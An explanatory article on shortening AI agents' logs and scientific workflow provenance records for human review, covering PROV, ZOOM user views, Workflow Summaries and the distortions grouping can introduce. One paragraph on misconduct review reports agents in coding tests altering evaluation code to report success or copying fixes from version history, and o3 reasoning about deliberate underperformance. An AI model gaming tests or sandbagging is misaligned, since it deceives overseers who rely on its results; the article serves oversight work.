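# Summarising AI agents' logs for human review: methods from workflow provenance, and what summaries leave out

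## What a provenance record and an agent's log contain

Provenance is the record of which data went into a result and which steps produced it. Scientists keep such records so that others can check a finding, trace a mistake to its source or repeat the work. Software now collects much of this record automatically. Scientific workflow systems, which run an analysis as a network of connected programs, were the first to do so. AI agents, which are language models that work through a task by calling tools, now leave comparable records. Both kinds of record soon become too long for a person to read, so readers rely on a shortened version.

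Provenance records and agents' logs both consist of steps and artefacts. A step is one recorded act of processing, such as a program's run or an agent's web search. An artefact is something that a step used or produced and that someone can inspect afterwards, such as a file, a table, a test result or an error message.

### Workflows, modules and ports

A scientific workflow describes a computation as a set of processing units and the data that pass between them. *Scientific Workflows and Provenance* (Cuevas-Vicenttín, Dey and colleagues, 2012) calls these units actors, and *Automatic vs Manual Provenance Abstractions* (Alper, Belhajjame and Goble, 2016) calls them activities. They are also commonly called modules. A module may be a local script, a call to a remote web service or a nested workflow. Data enter it through input ports and leave through output ports, and a data link joins an output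 port of one module to an input port of another. When the workflow runs, each link corresponds to an artefact that is both the output of the first module and the input of the second. In the simplest workflows, each module runs once, after every module before it has finished.

Alper (2014), in *Re-thinking Workflow Provenance against Data-Oriented Investigation Lifecycle*, describes a solar physics workflow built in a system called Taverna. The workflow first assembles a query and sends it to a catalogue of solar features, which returns the active regions on the Sun's surface in a chosen period. A module parses the reply. Each record in the reply supplies the parameters of a second query, to a catalogue of solar events, which returns the flares near that region. The remaining modules count the flares, add the count to the table of active regions and join the two sets of results. A physicist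 would probably describe the workflow as two look-ups and a merge. Adapters (or "shims") do much of the rest, putting data into the form that the next module expects.

### The plan and the record of one execution

A workflow description is a plan that specifies which modules should run and how data should pass between them, but it contains no results. Researchers call this plan prospective provenance and the record of a particular execution retrospective provenance. *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (2023), which proposes a standard format for packaging such records, describes retrospective provenance as "what actually happened". According to Alper, scientists regard the plan as the most important part of the provenance of their results, although it is incomplete without the execution record. That record shows which modules ran, in what order and whether they succeeded,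 what each one consumed and produced, and the lineage of an output back through intermediate results to the inputs. A reviewer can use it to find which inputs influenced an erroneous output, or which result files depend on a certain calibration setting. Cuevas-Vicenttín and colleagues note that comparing the record with the plan also reveals modules that never ran.

Even a complete execution record leaves out some of what could be observed in the run, before anyone summarises it. Cuevas-Vicenttín and colleagues write the provenance trace *T* as *R* − *I* + *M*, where *R* is the workflow run with everything observable in it, *I* is the observations that the system ignores as irrelevant, and *M* is the metadata that it adds. The level of detail is also a choice, since the same run can appear as a single activity, as a series of module runs, or with each module run split into the sub-processes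 that a computing cluster carried out.

### The W3C PROV model

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published *PROV-DM*, a general vocabulary for provenance with three core classes. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects; in computing it is usually a piece of data. An activity is a process, such as running a statistical analysis or editing a file, that takes time and uses, changes or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for an entity's existence or for what another agent does. The relations between them have past-tense names, such as "used", "wasGeneratedBy" and "wasDerivedFrom", because PROV describes only what has happened.

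Derivation is harder to establish than use. In an example from W3C, a painter mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Workflow systems have the same difficulty because the software that collects the record usually has no access to what happens inside a module. Alper reports that most of these systems mark every output of a module as influenced by every input. A reviewer who reads such a link as proof that one artefact depended on another may be wrong, even with the full record available.

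"Agent" has a broader meaning in PROV than in "AI agent". A PROV agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, which may be a person, an organisation or a piece of running software, such as the grammar checker the standard gives as an example. An AI agent, the person who set it the task and the company that runs it all qualify. PROV also has a relation for delegation, in which the delegating party keeps some responsibility for the outcome. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the model by making the AI agent a special kind of PROV agent. It treats the agent's tool runs and calls to a language model as activities, and prompts and responses as entities.

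| | Workflow system | PROV | AI agent's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | a module's run | activity | a tool call, a model call, a passage of reasoning |
| Artefact | data at a port | entity | an instruction, a file, a tool's output, an error message |
| Responsible party | the user, the workflow software | agent | the user, the operator, the AI agent |
| Plan | the workflow description | plan (a kind of entity) | the instructions, and any plan the AI agent writes |

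### An AI agent's log

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a system that uses tools, runs in a loop and decides for itself how to accomplish a task, and the agent's log as any records that its use generates. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the log into inputs, execution and outputs.

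The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task instructions and constraints, the list of available tools, and any standing instructions to the model. The user or test designer writes the task, the surrounding software (the scaffold) often adds its own prompts, and the model's provider may add more, so it can take some effort to work out exactly what text the model received.

An agent runs in a loop. At each turn the model writes a response, often preceded by a reasoning trace, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer or an action. The response usually contains a tool call, a structured request for the scaffold to run something, such as a web search, a command, a piece of code or a file edit. The scaffold runs it and passes the result or error message back to the model, and the next turn begins. The loop ends when the model submits its work or hits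 a limit on steps, time or cost. A log may also record file operations and network requests in the agent's working environment, along with timestamps and token counts (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Whether reasoning traces are available depends on the model and the set-up.

The outputs are the final report or other submission and, in a test, the grading. Kirgis and colleagues also want the log to include the grader's input, criteria and decision, because a faulty grader can mark sound work as a failure.

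Small details in a log can matter. Dubois and colleagues mention that in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark". This revealed to the model that it was being tested, and researchers noticed only later. Such an error message would probably be among the first things a summary left out.

Unlike a workflow's record, an agent's log has no fixed plan behind it. Souza and colleagues contrast the static paths of traditional workflows with agents' paths, which change with incoming data and the agent's own earlier outputs. An agent may write a plan before it starts, but plans leave much open. For *Atlas*, a paper on an interface for reviewing long agent runs, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents daily or nearly so. The interviewees reported that written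 plans had not settled which hypotheses the agent would prioritise or how it would resolve ambiguities. One had confirmed that an agent followed the intended plan, but later found an implementation error that had affected the result.

### Who reviews logs, and what they need from them

Reviewers need different things from a log depending on why they are reading it. They include researchers returning to a run they left unattended, developers debugging an agent, companies that deploy agents, and model evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

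Some reviewers want to check a claim in the final report. They need the claim, the artefact it rests on, and the step that produced that artefact, including the step's settings. One researcher interviewed by Suh and colleagues discovered by accident that an agent had set a sample limit of 20 where the experiment called for 2,000. Another found that a single wrong conditional statement had invalidated a whole experiment, and caught it only because a specialist noticed that the result looked suspicious. Twelve interviews cannot show how common such errors are, but in both cases the fault was in a line of code, and someone reading only the conclusions would not find it.

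The kind of link between a claim and an artefact also matters. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that merely influenced it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for any conclusion. A reviewer needs the supporting evidence to check a claim, and the influencing events, including any false memories, to find the cause of a failure.

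Reviewers find an error by working backwards from a bad result through intermediate artefacts such as tool outputs, error messages and successive versions of a file. Sometimes the fault lies outside the agent. Kirgis and colleagues re-examined an airline customer-service test on which agents had scored poorly. They gave language-model judges the full prompt, the log, the agent's submission and the official answer, then checked each question by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were defective: nine had official answers that contradicted the airline's stated policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing them raised the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents' actions alone could not have revealed this, because the faults were in the instructions, the database and the answer key.

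A reviewer investigating misconduct needs the widest selection of material from the log. Agents in coding tests have retrieved the correct fix from the project's version history instead of working it out, and have altered the evaluation code so that it reported success. Whether an unexpected route counts as cheating depends on what the instructions allowed, so Kirgis and colleagues insist that the reviewer have the full set of instructions and constraints. The reviewer may need the reasoning trace just as much. In one published test, OpenAI's o3 model reasoned about deliberately underperforming and then gave an honest answer, so its output was the same as it would have been without that reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues picked their cases to argue for log analysis, so the cases show what reviewers can need but not how often they need it. Their point about rare events also applies directly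 to summaries. When the question is whether an agent ever deleted a database, a few confirmed incidents settle it and false alarms are easy to dismiss, so missing an incident is the more serious mistake.

Scientists also publish provenance. Alper and colleagues looked at the bundles of files that researchers share alongside their experiments. The bundles typically contain the whole provenance graph as proof of conduct, a simplified view of the analysis, and a subset of the data. The scientist chooses which steps and artefacts to include in the simplified view and the subset.

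### How large the records are

Workflows can contain 50 or more steps, and Alper and colleagues report that up to 70% of the steps adapt data. Much of the evidence comes from *Common Motifs in Scientific Workflows*, in which Garijo, Alper and colleagues classified the steps of 177 workflows by hand according to their function. In most of the scientific fields they covered, data preparation made up more than 60% of the data-handling operations, and they say its abundance is a major obstacle to understanding a workflow. Cuevas-Vicenttín and colleagues cite a lower figure, from a study of 560 workflows in which just over 30% of tasks were shims, which adapt data between steps. The figures may differ partly because Garijo and colleagues also count sorting, merging and filtering as preparation. By either measure, a large part of a workflow's record describes work of little scientific interest,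 and the whole record can be larger than the data it describes.

Fifty steps is a short run for an agent. Kirgis and colleagues describe thousands of actions and millions of tokens of reasoning in a single task. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, agents attempted 40 security challenges ten times each, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so the 400 logs could have totalled a billion tokens. Dubois and colleagues call reading every transcript impractical for large collections and suggest sampling, reading only the start and end of some logs, or reading a few turns on either side of a moment of interest.

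Suh and colleagues describe a hypothetical researcher who asks an agent why step-by-step prompting improves accuracy on some reasoning tests and not on others. By the next morning the agent has processed more than 120 papers, generated 12 hypotheses, run 46 experiments and produced 166 reports. It has also narrowed six families of models to two and adopted a scoring threshold that excluded partially correct answers. The 12 researchers they interviewed described real runs lasting from five minutes to more than 19 hours, and said they needed between half an hour and three hours, sometimes more, to make sense of the results. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what the agent had decided and why. Suh and colleagues argue that asking the agent for a summary only partly solves this, because it works best for reviewers who already know what they are looking for, and a researcher who doesn't know about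 the scoring threshold has no reason to ask about it.

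## How workflow systems group steps and filter the record

Workflow researchers began using rules to shorten provenance records in the mid-2000s. A scientist told the software which steps mattered, and the software derived a smaller record that still showed how those steps depended on one another. The main reason for shortening the records was their size. *On user views in scientific workflow systems* (Davidson, Chen and colleagues) cites an estimate that provenance can be ten times as large as the workflow's input data.

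### The shared scheme

These methods work on a derivation graph, which links steps and artefacts to show what used or produced what. Alper and colleagues describe a process that takes such a graph and an abstraction policy and produces a smaller graph. The policy specifies which steps or artefacts stay visible, and may also specify what happens to the rest. A system can merge an unwanted step into a neighbour, or remove it and reconnect the steps on either side. Many systems also require the result to meet certain conditions, such as showing no dependency that is absent from the full record.

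Most abstraction systems apply the policy to the record of an execution, but those designed for workflows usually apply it to the plan. Each step in a run executes a module in the plan, so grouping the modules also groups the steps, and the same grouping can be reused for every later run. Cheney and Perera (2014), in *An Analytical Survey of Provenance Sanitization*, reviewed seven methods for hiding parts of a provenance graph and found that only one, ZOOM, respects this relation between a program and the record of its execution.

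### ZOOM's user views

ZOOM\*UserViews, or ZOOM, came from the University of Pennsylvania. *Towards a Model of Provenance and User Views in Scientific Workflows* (Cohen, Cohen-Boulakia and Davidson, 2006) proposed a model in which a scientist could ask for provenance at different levels of detail. *Zoom\*UserViews* (Biton, Cohen-Boulakia and Davidson, 2007) demonstrated a working system. *Querying and Managing Provenance through User Views in Scientific workflow* (Biton, Davidson and colleagues, 2008) formalised the idea and gave an algorithm for it.

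A user view puts each of a workflow's modules into exactly one group. The reader sees each group as a single module, which the papers call a composite module. To make a view, the user opens a diagram of the workflow and marks the modules that matter. ZOOM works out the groups and redraws the diagram each time the user marks or unmarks a module.

*Provenance in Scientific Workflow Systems* (Davidson, Cohen-Boulakia and colleagues, 2007) uses the example of a biology workflow that infers an evolutionary tree from a set of sequences. One module aligns the sequences and another refines the alignment. A loop of three modules then supplies random seeds, searches for candidate trees and checks whether the search has gone far enough. The last module computes a consensus of the candidates.

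Joe, a hypothetical user, marks the refinement, tree search and consensus steps. ZOOM groups the initial alignment with the refinement, puts the whole loop around the tree search in a second group, and leaves the consensus module on its own. When Joe asks where the final tree came from, the answer no longer includes the unrefined alignment. Mary marks only the refinement and the consensus. ZOOM then groups the loop with the consensus module, so her answer omits the five candidate trees as well as the unrefined alignment.

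ZOOM allows at most one marked module per group, because that module gives the group its meaning. The view must not add or remove dependencies between marked modules. It must also be minimal, meaning that merging any two groups would break these rules. ZOOM treats the workflow's overall input and output as marked even if the user doesn't mark them.

### The grouping algorithm on a small workflow

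Biton, Davidson and colleagues (2009), in *Optimizing User Views for Workflows*, restate the algorithm compactly. It depends on elementary paths, which are paths that pass through no marked module between their two ends. For each unmarked module *v* the algorithm computes two sets:

- *R*⁻(*v*) contains the marked modules from which an elementary path leads to *v*. These are the nearest marked modules upstream.
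- *R*⁺(*v*) contains the marked modules to which an elementary path leads from *v*. These are the nearest marked modules downstream.

For a marked module, both sets contain only the module itself. The algorithm then forms groups in three stages:

1. If *R*⁻(*v*) or *R*⁺(*v*) contains exactly one module, *v* joins that module's group.
2. Unmarked modules that are still outside any marked module's group merge with each other if they have the same *R*⁻ and the same *R*⁺.
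3. Two of the resulting unmarked groups merge if the combined group passes a test at its edges. Every member with a link leading out must have the same *R*⁻ as the combined group, and every member with a link leading in must have the same *R*⁺ as the combined group. (A group's sets are the unions of its members' sets.) This repeats until no pair passes.

A hypothetical workflow for studying river flooding has seven modules. Parse turns a gauge's log file into a table of water levels, and Correct adjusts those levels for instrument drift. Estimate works out daily rainfall from radar images. Join combines levels and rainfall by date, and Convert changes the units. Fit produces a flood model from the converted table, and Plot charts the same table.

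```
gauge file ----> Parse --> Correct --+                      +--> Fit ---> flood model
                                     +--> Join --> Convert --+
radar images --> Estimate -----------+                      +--> Plot --> chart
```

A hydrologist marks Correct, Estimate, Fit and Plot, because these involve scientific judgement. That leaves three unmarked modules, with the following sets.

| Unmarked module | *R*⁻ (nearest marked upstream) | *R*⁺ (nearest marked downstream) | Where it goes |
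|---|---|---|---|
| Parse | workflow input | Correct | into Correct's group |
| Join | Correct, Estimate | Fit, Plot | into a group with Convert |
| Convert | Correct, Estimate | Fit, Plot | into a group with Join |

ZOOM as first published doesn't allow a module to be grouped with the workflow's input or output, so Parse can only go with Correct. Join and Convert each have two marked modules on either side. Grouping either of them with a marked module would distort the dependencies, so they form their own group without one. The seven modules become five groups: Parse with Correct, Estimate, Join with Convert, Fit, and Plot.

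A town planner who only wants to know how the model and the chart came about might mark just Fit and Plot. The other five modules then all have the workflow input as their *R*⁻ and the set of Fit and Plot as their *R*⁺, so they merge into one group and the planner sees three boxes.

How small a view can be depends on *k*, the number of marked modules, including the input and output. Biton and colleagues analyse a slightly relaxed version of the algorithm that can also group modules with the input or output. They prove that its view never has more than (2^(*k*−1) − *k*)² + *k* groups, however many modules the workflow contains, and that some workflows need that many. For *k* = 10 the limit is 252,014, which is too many groups for a reader to use. The limit is much lower for series-parallel workflows, which consist of pieces joined end to end or side by side, as in the flood example, with no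 links between parallel branches. They need at most 2*k* − 3 groups when *k* is at least 3, or 17 for *k* = 10.

Biton and colleagues say that many of the scientific workflows they encountered have this structure. For these workflows, they provide an algorithm that always finds the smallest view, in time proportional to the number of modules. ZOOM's algorithm takes time that grows with the square of that number and can miss the smallest view. In one of their examples, it returns twice as many groups as necessary. When they wrote, it was not known whether any efficient algorithm could find the smallest view for every workflow.

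### Filtering the execution record

To answer a question about a particular run, ZOOM applies the groups to the execution record. Cheney and Perera describe the result as a quotient graph. A graph *G* = (*V*, *E*), with nodes *V* and links *E*, has its nodes divided into blocks *V*₁, …, *V*ₙ that do not overlap. The quotient has one node for each block, and a link from *V*ᵢ to *V*ⱼ, for *i* ≠ *j*, exactly when *G* has a link from some node in *V*ᵢ to some node in *V*ⱼ. The quotient omits links between nodes in the same block.

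In ZOOM's run graphs, the nodes are steps, and each link carries the artefacts that passed from one step to the next. An artefact that passed only between members of one group disappears along with its link. The two views have the following effect in the flood workflow when each module runs once.

| Artefact | Link that carries it | Hydrologist's view | Planner's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge file | input → Parse | visible | visible |
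| Radar images | input → Estimate | visible | visible |
| Parsed levels | Parse → Correct | hidden | hidden |
| Corrected levels | Correct → Join | visible | hidden |
| Rainfall table | Estimate → Join | visible | hidden |
| Joined table | Join → Convert | hidden | hidden |
| Converted table | Convert → Fit and Plot | visible | visible |
| Flood model | Fit → output | visible | visible |
| Chart | Plot → output | visible | visible |

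The hydrologist marked the Correct step because adjusting for drift calls for judgement. The obvious way to check the adjustment is to compare the levels before and after it. The view shows the corrected levels but not the parsed ones, so a reader can find the earlier values only in the gauge file, in whatever format the instrument writes.

A module may run several times, so ZOOM must also determine which steps belong to the same execution of a group. Cohen-Boulakia, Biton and colleagues outline the procedure in *Addressing the Provenance Challenge using ZOOM*. ZOOM creates a composite step for any step that doesn't yet have one, then adds every step that has a link to or from a member and whose module is in the same group. They tried this on a brain-imaging workflow that several research teams had used to compare their provenance systems. One of its modules works out how to warp each of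 four brain images to match a reference image, and another reslices the image accordingly. Grouping those two modules gives the run four composite steps, one for each image.

When a workflow contains a loop, grouping can hide the repetition as well as the intermediate data. In the 2007 demonstration by Biton and colleagues, a workflow runs its alignment modules twice, with a module that modifies the alignment in between. A user who marks the modification module sees two executions of the alignment group and the data that passed between them. If the user leaves it unmarked, it joins the alignment group and links the two passes, so the user sees only one execution.

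ZOOM defines the inputs of a composite step as whatever its members read that no other member produced, and the outputs as whatever its members wrote that no other member read. The definition of outputs fails when an artefact has readers both inside and outside the group. Suppose the flood workflow had an eighth module, also marked, that took the joined table and listed the missing days. The third stage of the algorithm would still put Join and Convert in one group. The new module, outside the group, would read the joined table, but the definition, taken literally, would not count the table as an output because Convert reads it too. ZOOM's actual query avoids this problem because it deletes only the exchanges inside a group, so the table's link to the new module would remain.

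That query first traces the artefact's whole history through the full record. It then deletes the exchanges inside groups and replaces each remaining step with the composite step that contains it. Biton and colleagues chose this order because it needs one recursive search of the database instead of the three that the more direct method needs. This order also keeps the full record intact, so a user can mark another module and see the answer redrawn.

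ZOOM needs the log to record only when each step started, what data it read and wrote, and the time of each read and write. It uses these times to narrow the dependencies, since an output can depend only on data that its step read before writing it. This is somewhat more precise than the usual practice of linking every output of a step to all its inputs. ZOOM also assumes that no step overwrites existing data, so each artefact has its own identifier and at most one step that produced it.

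In the brain-imaging example, Cohen-Boulakia and colleagues asked for the provenance of the first resliced image under three views and got a different answer each time. With every module visible, the image comes from the reslicing step, which used warp parameters computed by the step before it. When those two steps are grouped, the image comes directly from the original and reference images and their header files, and the answer omits the warp parameters. When the entire workflow is one box, the query returns nothing, because the resliced image is inside the box. The researchers regard this as correct behaviour, partly because they also intended user views to control who may see what. But a reviewer who wants to know whether the software distorted an image would probably inspect the warp parameters first, and only the first view shows them.

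Cheney and Perera call it extremely powerful to derive provenance views from groups of modules defined after the fact. But they doubt that ZOOM's method would extend to workflows with complicated control flow or to groups that share a module, and they note that the ZOOM papers only sketch the method.

### Workflow Summaries

ZOOM requires someone to mark the modules of each workflow individually. *Workflow Summaries*, a system developed at the University of Manchester, instead lets the user write rules about kinds of module. Alper, Belhajjame and colleagues introduced the system in *Small Is Beautiful* (2013) and tested it on real workflows from Taverna.

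The rules refer to function labels, which the papers call motifs. Garijo and colleagues developed these labels by classifying workflow steps by hand. They distinguished motifs that describe what a module does with data, such as filtering it or changing its format, from motifs that describe how the workflow implements it. Alper presents the motifs as independent of scientific field, so a format conversion gets the same label in astronomy as in genetics.

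An abstraction policy in this system is a list of pairs, each consisting of a motif and an action. Two actions are available:

- **Collapse** merges a module with a neighbour, either upstream or downstream, and shows the two as one group.
- **Eliminate** removes the module and replaces the links on either side of it with an indirect link.

In the flood workflow, a policy might collapse parsing into the module after it and unit conversion into the module before it. Parse would then be grouped with Correct, and Convert with Join, which gives the same five groups as the hydrologist's marks in ZOOM. The hydrologist would not have to mark anything, and the same policy would work on other workflows with the same labels.

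Eliminating Parse, Join and Convert removes three steps from the graph but only one of its nine artefacts, the joined table, which lay between two eliminated modules. An ordinary link stands for one artefact, but an indirect link has a different one at each end, so Correct's output (the corrected levels) and Fit's input (the converted table) both stay visible. The corrected levels now lead directly to the converted table, and no step shows what happened to them in between.

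Rules based on function can also be quite specific. Alper and colleagues describe a policy for analyses that run on remote web services, which typically require requests in a strict format such as XML, a text format for structured data. Some adapters build the request, and others extract the result from the reply. The policy collapses request builders into the analysis that follows them and result extractors into the analysis that precedes them. Ideally, the resulting group takes in and produces ordinary data, with the XML messages hidden inside. A policy that collapsed every adapter upstream where possible would put the request builder in the previous analysis's group, so an XML message would pass between the two groups.

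Somebody has to attach the labels that such a policy relies on, although Alper and colleagues point out that a workflow may already have suitable annotations, made for another purpose. A rule also treats all modules with the same label alike. If one unit conversion is error-prone and the others are routine, a ZOOM user can mark the risky one, while a rule that hides unit conversions hides all of them. Collapsing also lacks ZOOM's guarantee about dependencies. Alper (2016) later defined such reductions formally, as transformations of the workflow graph, in the thesis *Towards Harnessing Computational Workflow Provenance for Experiment Reporting*.

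### Sub-workflows drawn by hand

Scientists were grouping modules long before either system existed. Large workflows often consist of several nested workflows, called sub-workflows, and readers must open a sub-workflow to see its steps. Alper and colleagues examine a text-mining workflow whose author had arranged 19 modules in five sub-workflows. The sub-workflows fetch the contents of files, extract the text, clean it, split it into sentences and detect terms. Each contains a major processing step and the adapters that prepare its input or tidy its output.

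Sub-workflows are part of the workflow's design, so every run of that version has the same grouping, whereas ZOOM and *Workflow Summaries* can produce several views of one workflow for different readers. A sub-workflow reflects one person's decision while building the analysis, and Alper and colleagues knew of no workflow system that helped authors divide a large workflow into parts. The advantage of grouping steps by hand is that the author can check whether the data crossing each boundary makes sense there, and move the boundary if it doesn't. ZOOM and *Workflow Summaries*, which group steps automatically, don't make this check.

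Workflow authors can also keep a particular artefact visible by promoting a module's output port, which makes its data an output of the whole sub-workflow. In the term-detection part of the text-mining workflow, one module concatenates two strings and passes the result to the next. The workflow's author promoted the concatenated string, so it appears at the top level even though both modules are inside the box. Alper and colleagues call this a lineage bookmark. In the flood workflow, a hydrologist working by hand could put Parse and Correct in one box and bookmark the parsed levels, which would make the drift correction easy to check.

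### Why artefacts stay visible only as a by-product

ZOOM's policy is a list of modules, while the policy in *Workflow Summaries* is a list of module functions with an action for each. Neither kind of policy can express the request "keep the joined table". Under grouping, whether an artefact stays visible depends only on the modules at the two ends of its link, not on its contents. If φ(*u*) is the group that contains module *u*, the link from *u* to *v* stays visible exactly when φ(*u*) ≠ φ(*v*). ZOOM specially protects only the workflow's own inputs and outputs.

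A user can try to reveal an artefact by marking the module that produced it, but this does not always work. Suppose the hydrologist in the flood example wants to see the joined table, perhaps to find out which days the join dropped, and marks Join as significant. Join is then the only marked module upstream of Convert, so the algorithm puts Convert in Join's group and hides the table that passes between them. Marking Convert instead also fails, because Convert is then the only marked module downstream of Join, and the algorithm again groups the two. To see the table, the hydrologist has to mark both modules as scientifically significant, even though Convert only converts units.

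The same thing will happen wherever an adapter follows a module of interest and has no other marked module upstream. The group's visible output is then the adapter's output, which may be more useful than the module's (a result without its XML wrapping) or less useful (a result repackaged for the next service). The policy has no information to distinguish these cases. Alper and colleagues similarly attribute both systems' poor results on data in their 2016 comparison to policies based only on the significance of activities.

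Some policies do refer to artefacts, mostly in research on hiding confidential provenance. Cheney and Perera describe "security views", in which a workflow's owner marks individual data channels as accessible or inaccessible, and ProvAbs, which lets the user select artefacts as well as steps for merging. They also describe ProPub, whose users can require that a particular node, such as a data item, stay in the published graph. A reviewer could use such a requirement to keep the joined table. According to Alper and colleagues, ProPub policies are hard to use for workflows that scientists run repeatedly, because each policy has to name individual nodes in the record of a particular run.

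## What grouping can distort, and the conditions set against it

Grouping steps can make a record show dependencies that never existed, and removing steps can break real ones. Designers of these systems therefore set conditions that a simplified record must meet. Alper and colleagues list five: soundness, completeness of dependencies, absence of cycles, alternation of steps and data, and validity under a provenance model.

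### How a group creates false dependencies

Suppose one step reads an artefact *x* and writes *p*, while an unconnected step reads *y* and writes *q*. A group that contains both steps reads *x* and *y* and writes *p* and *q*.

```
Full record                 Grouped record

x --> step 1 --> p          x --+           +--> p
                                +--> group -+
y --> step 2 --> q          y --+           +--> q
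```

A reader who assumes, as is usual, that every output of a step depends on every input will conclude that *p* and *q* each depend on both *x* and *y*. Two of those four dependencies are false. If *y* is later found to be corrupt, the reader will discard *p* for no reason. If *p* is wrong, the reader may waste time checking *y*.

The text-mining workflow that Alper and colleagues examined contains a real example of a false dependency. Its term-detection sub-workflow takes a list of sentences as an input, and one of its outputs is a concatenated string that the author bookmarked. The sentences contribute nothing to that string. But the sub-workflow is a single box at the top level, so the string, which the bookmark made visible, appears to depend on them.

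### The five conditions

A simplified record is sound if every dependency it shows between artefacts is also in the full record. Soundness only compares the two records, so it does not correct errors in the full one. If the workflow system linked an output to an input that had no effect on it, a sound simplified record may repeat the mistake.

Completeness is the reverse requirement, that if one visible artefact depends on another in the full record, the simplified record must still show that dependency. Grouping usually satisfies this because, as Cheney and Perera explain, merging nodes preserves every path between the nodes that remain. Deletion may break such a path. In a minimal example from *ProvAbs*, by Missier, Bryans and colleagues (2014), deleting a step that uses one artefact and generates another leaves nothing connecting the two.

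Grouping creates a cycle when a path leaves a group and comes back into it. In the flood workflow, a group that contains Correct and Convert but not Join would create one. The corrected levels go out of the group to Join, and the joined table comes back in to Convert. A reader would conclude that the corrected levels depend on the joined table, which depends on the corrected levels. No existing workflow system could run such a design, because each step needs all its inputs before it starts.

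PROV allows some cycles, because a program may create an object and then use it. Missier and colleagues still object to cycles that come from grouping. They treat a merged artefact as created when its last member appears, and as used when any step first uses one of its members. A step that both generates and uses the merged artefact would then imply that all the members existed before any step used one of them, a restriction that may not be in the full record.

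Alternation, which the papers call bipartiteness, means that a step always comes between two artefacts, using one and generating the other. When *Workflow Summaries* eliminates a module, it leaves indirect links that break this pattern.

Validity means that the result is still a proper record under a model such as PROV. W3C defines four kinds of constraint, which cover uniqueness, the order of events, impossible combinations and types. For example, nothing can be both an entity and an activity. Redaction can break the type rules. In one method that Cheney and Perera describe, a grey triangle replaces both a heart operation and the surgeon who performed it, and PROV has no type for such a node. W3C compares validity to logical consistency, so a valid record can still be false.

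Alper and colleagues assess four ways of simplifying a workflow against these conditions:

| Condition | ZOOM | Collapse | Eliminate | Sub-workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | yes | no | yes | no |
| Completeness | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No cycles | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Alternation | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Validity | yes | yes | yes | yes |

ZOOM's "yes" for soundness needs qualifying, because Biton and colleagues define soundness in terms of paths between marked modules, and a view can meet that definition while showing a false dependency between artefacts. This can happen in a simpler flood workflow without Join and Convert, where Fit and Plot each read both the corrected levels and the rainfall table. If a planner marks Fit and Plot, ZOOM merges Parse, Correct and Estimate because they have the same nearest marked modules on both sides. The merged group reads the gauge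 file and the radar images, and writes the levels and the rainfall table. As with *x*, *y*, *p* and *q*, a reader could wrongly conclude that the rainfall figures came partly from the river gauge. ZOOM doesn't detect the problem because it treats the workflow's entire input as one marked module, so it doesn't distinguish the gauge file from the radar images.

None of the four methods meets all five conditions, and Alper and colleagues don't think every reader needs all five. They argue that the choice should depend on what the simplified record is for, and they see ZOOM's soundness rule as designed for debugging.

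### Splitting unsound groups

One way to repair an unsound view is to split the groups that make it unsound. In the simpler flood workflow, separating Estimate from Parse and Correct removes the false link between the gauge and the rainfall, and adds one box to the view. Splitting every group into single steps would always work, but it would restore the full record, so a good repair adds as few boxes as possible.

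In *Detecting and resolving unsound workflow views for correct provenance analysis*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2009) proved that it is NP-hard to split each unsound group into the fewest parts that make the view sound. An algorithm that always did this efficiently would also give efficient solutions to a large class of problems for which none are known. Their proof starts from one of these, the independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of nodes in a graph with no link between any two of them.

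The result concerns the best repair, but a reviewer can often manage with a good one. Sun and colleagues defined two weaker standards, weak and strong local optimality, and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for each. In their experiments, the strong version produced better repairs than the weak one and took little extra time. *WOLVES* describes a demonstration system they built that finds and corrects unsound views.

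Liu, Davidson and Chen (2011), in *Generating sound workflow views for correct provenance analysis*, considered building a view from scratch for a user who marks the relevant steps and wants the smallest sound view with at most one of them in each group. They proved that this problem, like repair, is NP-hard, and again offered polynomial-time algorithms that find only a local optimum. The problem is close to one that Biton and colleagues had left open two years earlier, although the two papers define soundness differently.

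### Labelling a group's true dependencies

A false dependency arises because the reader has to guess what happens inside the group. Bao, Davidson and Milo (2012), in *Labeling Workflow Views with Fine-Grained Dependencies*, keep the group as it is and attach a table of which outputs depend on which inputs. For the group with *x*, *y*, *p* and *q*, the table is:

| | *p* | *q* |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 | 0 |
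| *y* | 0 | 1 |

If every output is assumed to depend on every input, as is usually done, the dependency table contains only ones. Bao and colleagues call these black-box dependencies, and call the true ones white-box dependencies. Between them are grey-box dependencies, where a workflow's owner adds false dependencies to conceal how a module works. Two readers of the same run can therefore get different answers about whether one artefact depends on another. A reviewer would need to know which kind of table a view uses.

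Software can compute a group's table from its modules' tables. If all the outputs of one module feed the inputs of the next, and their tables are the matrices *A* and *B*, the table for the pair is the Boolean product *AB*. Its entry for input *i* and output *j* is 1 when some intermediate artefact *k* has *A*ᵢₖ = 1 and *B*ₖⱼ = 1. For branching workflows, the software can apply the same reasoning along every path from an input to an output.

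Bao and colleagues label each artefact as soon as a step produces it, so that questions about dependencies can be answered while the workflow is still running. The software checks whether one artefact depends on another by comparing their labels with a label for the view. The artefacts' labels stay the same whichever view the reader chooses. For workflows whose loops and nested parts follow certain patterns, the labels grow only with the logarithm of the number of artefacts, and the time for each comparison doesn't grow with the size of the run.

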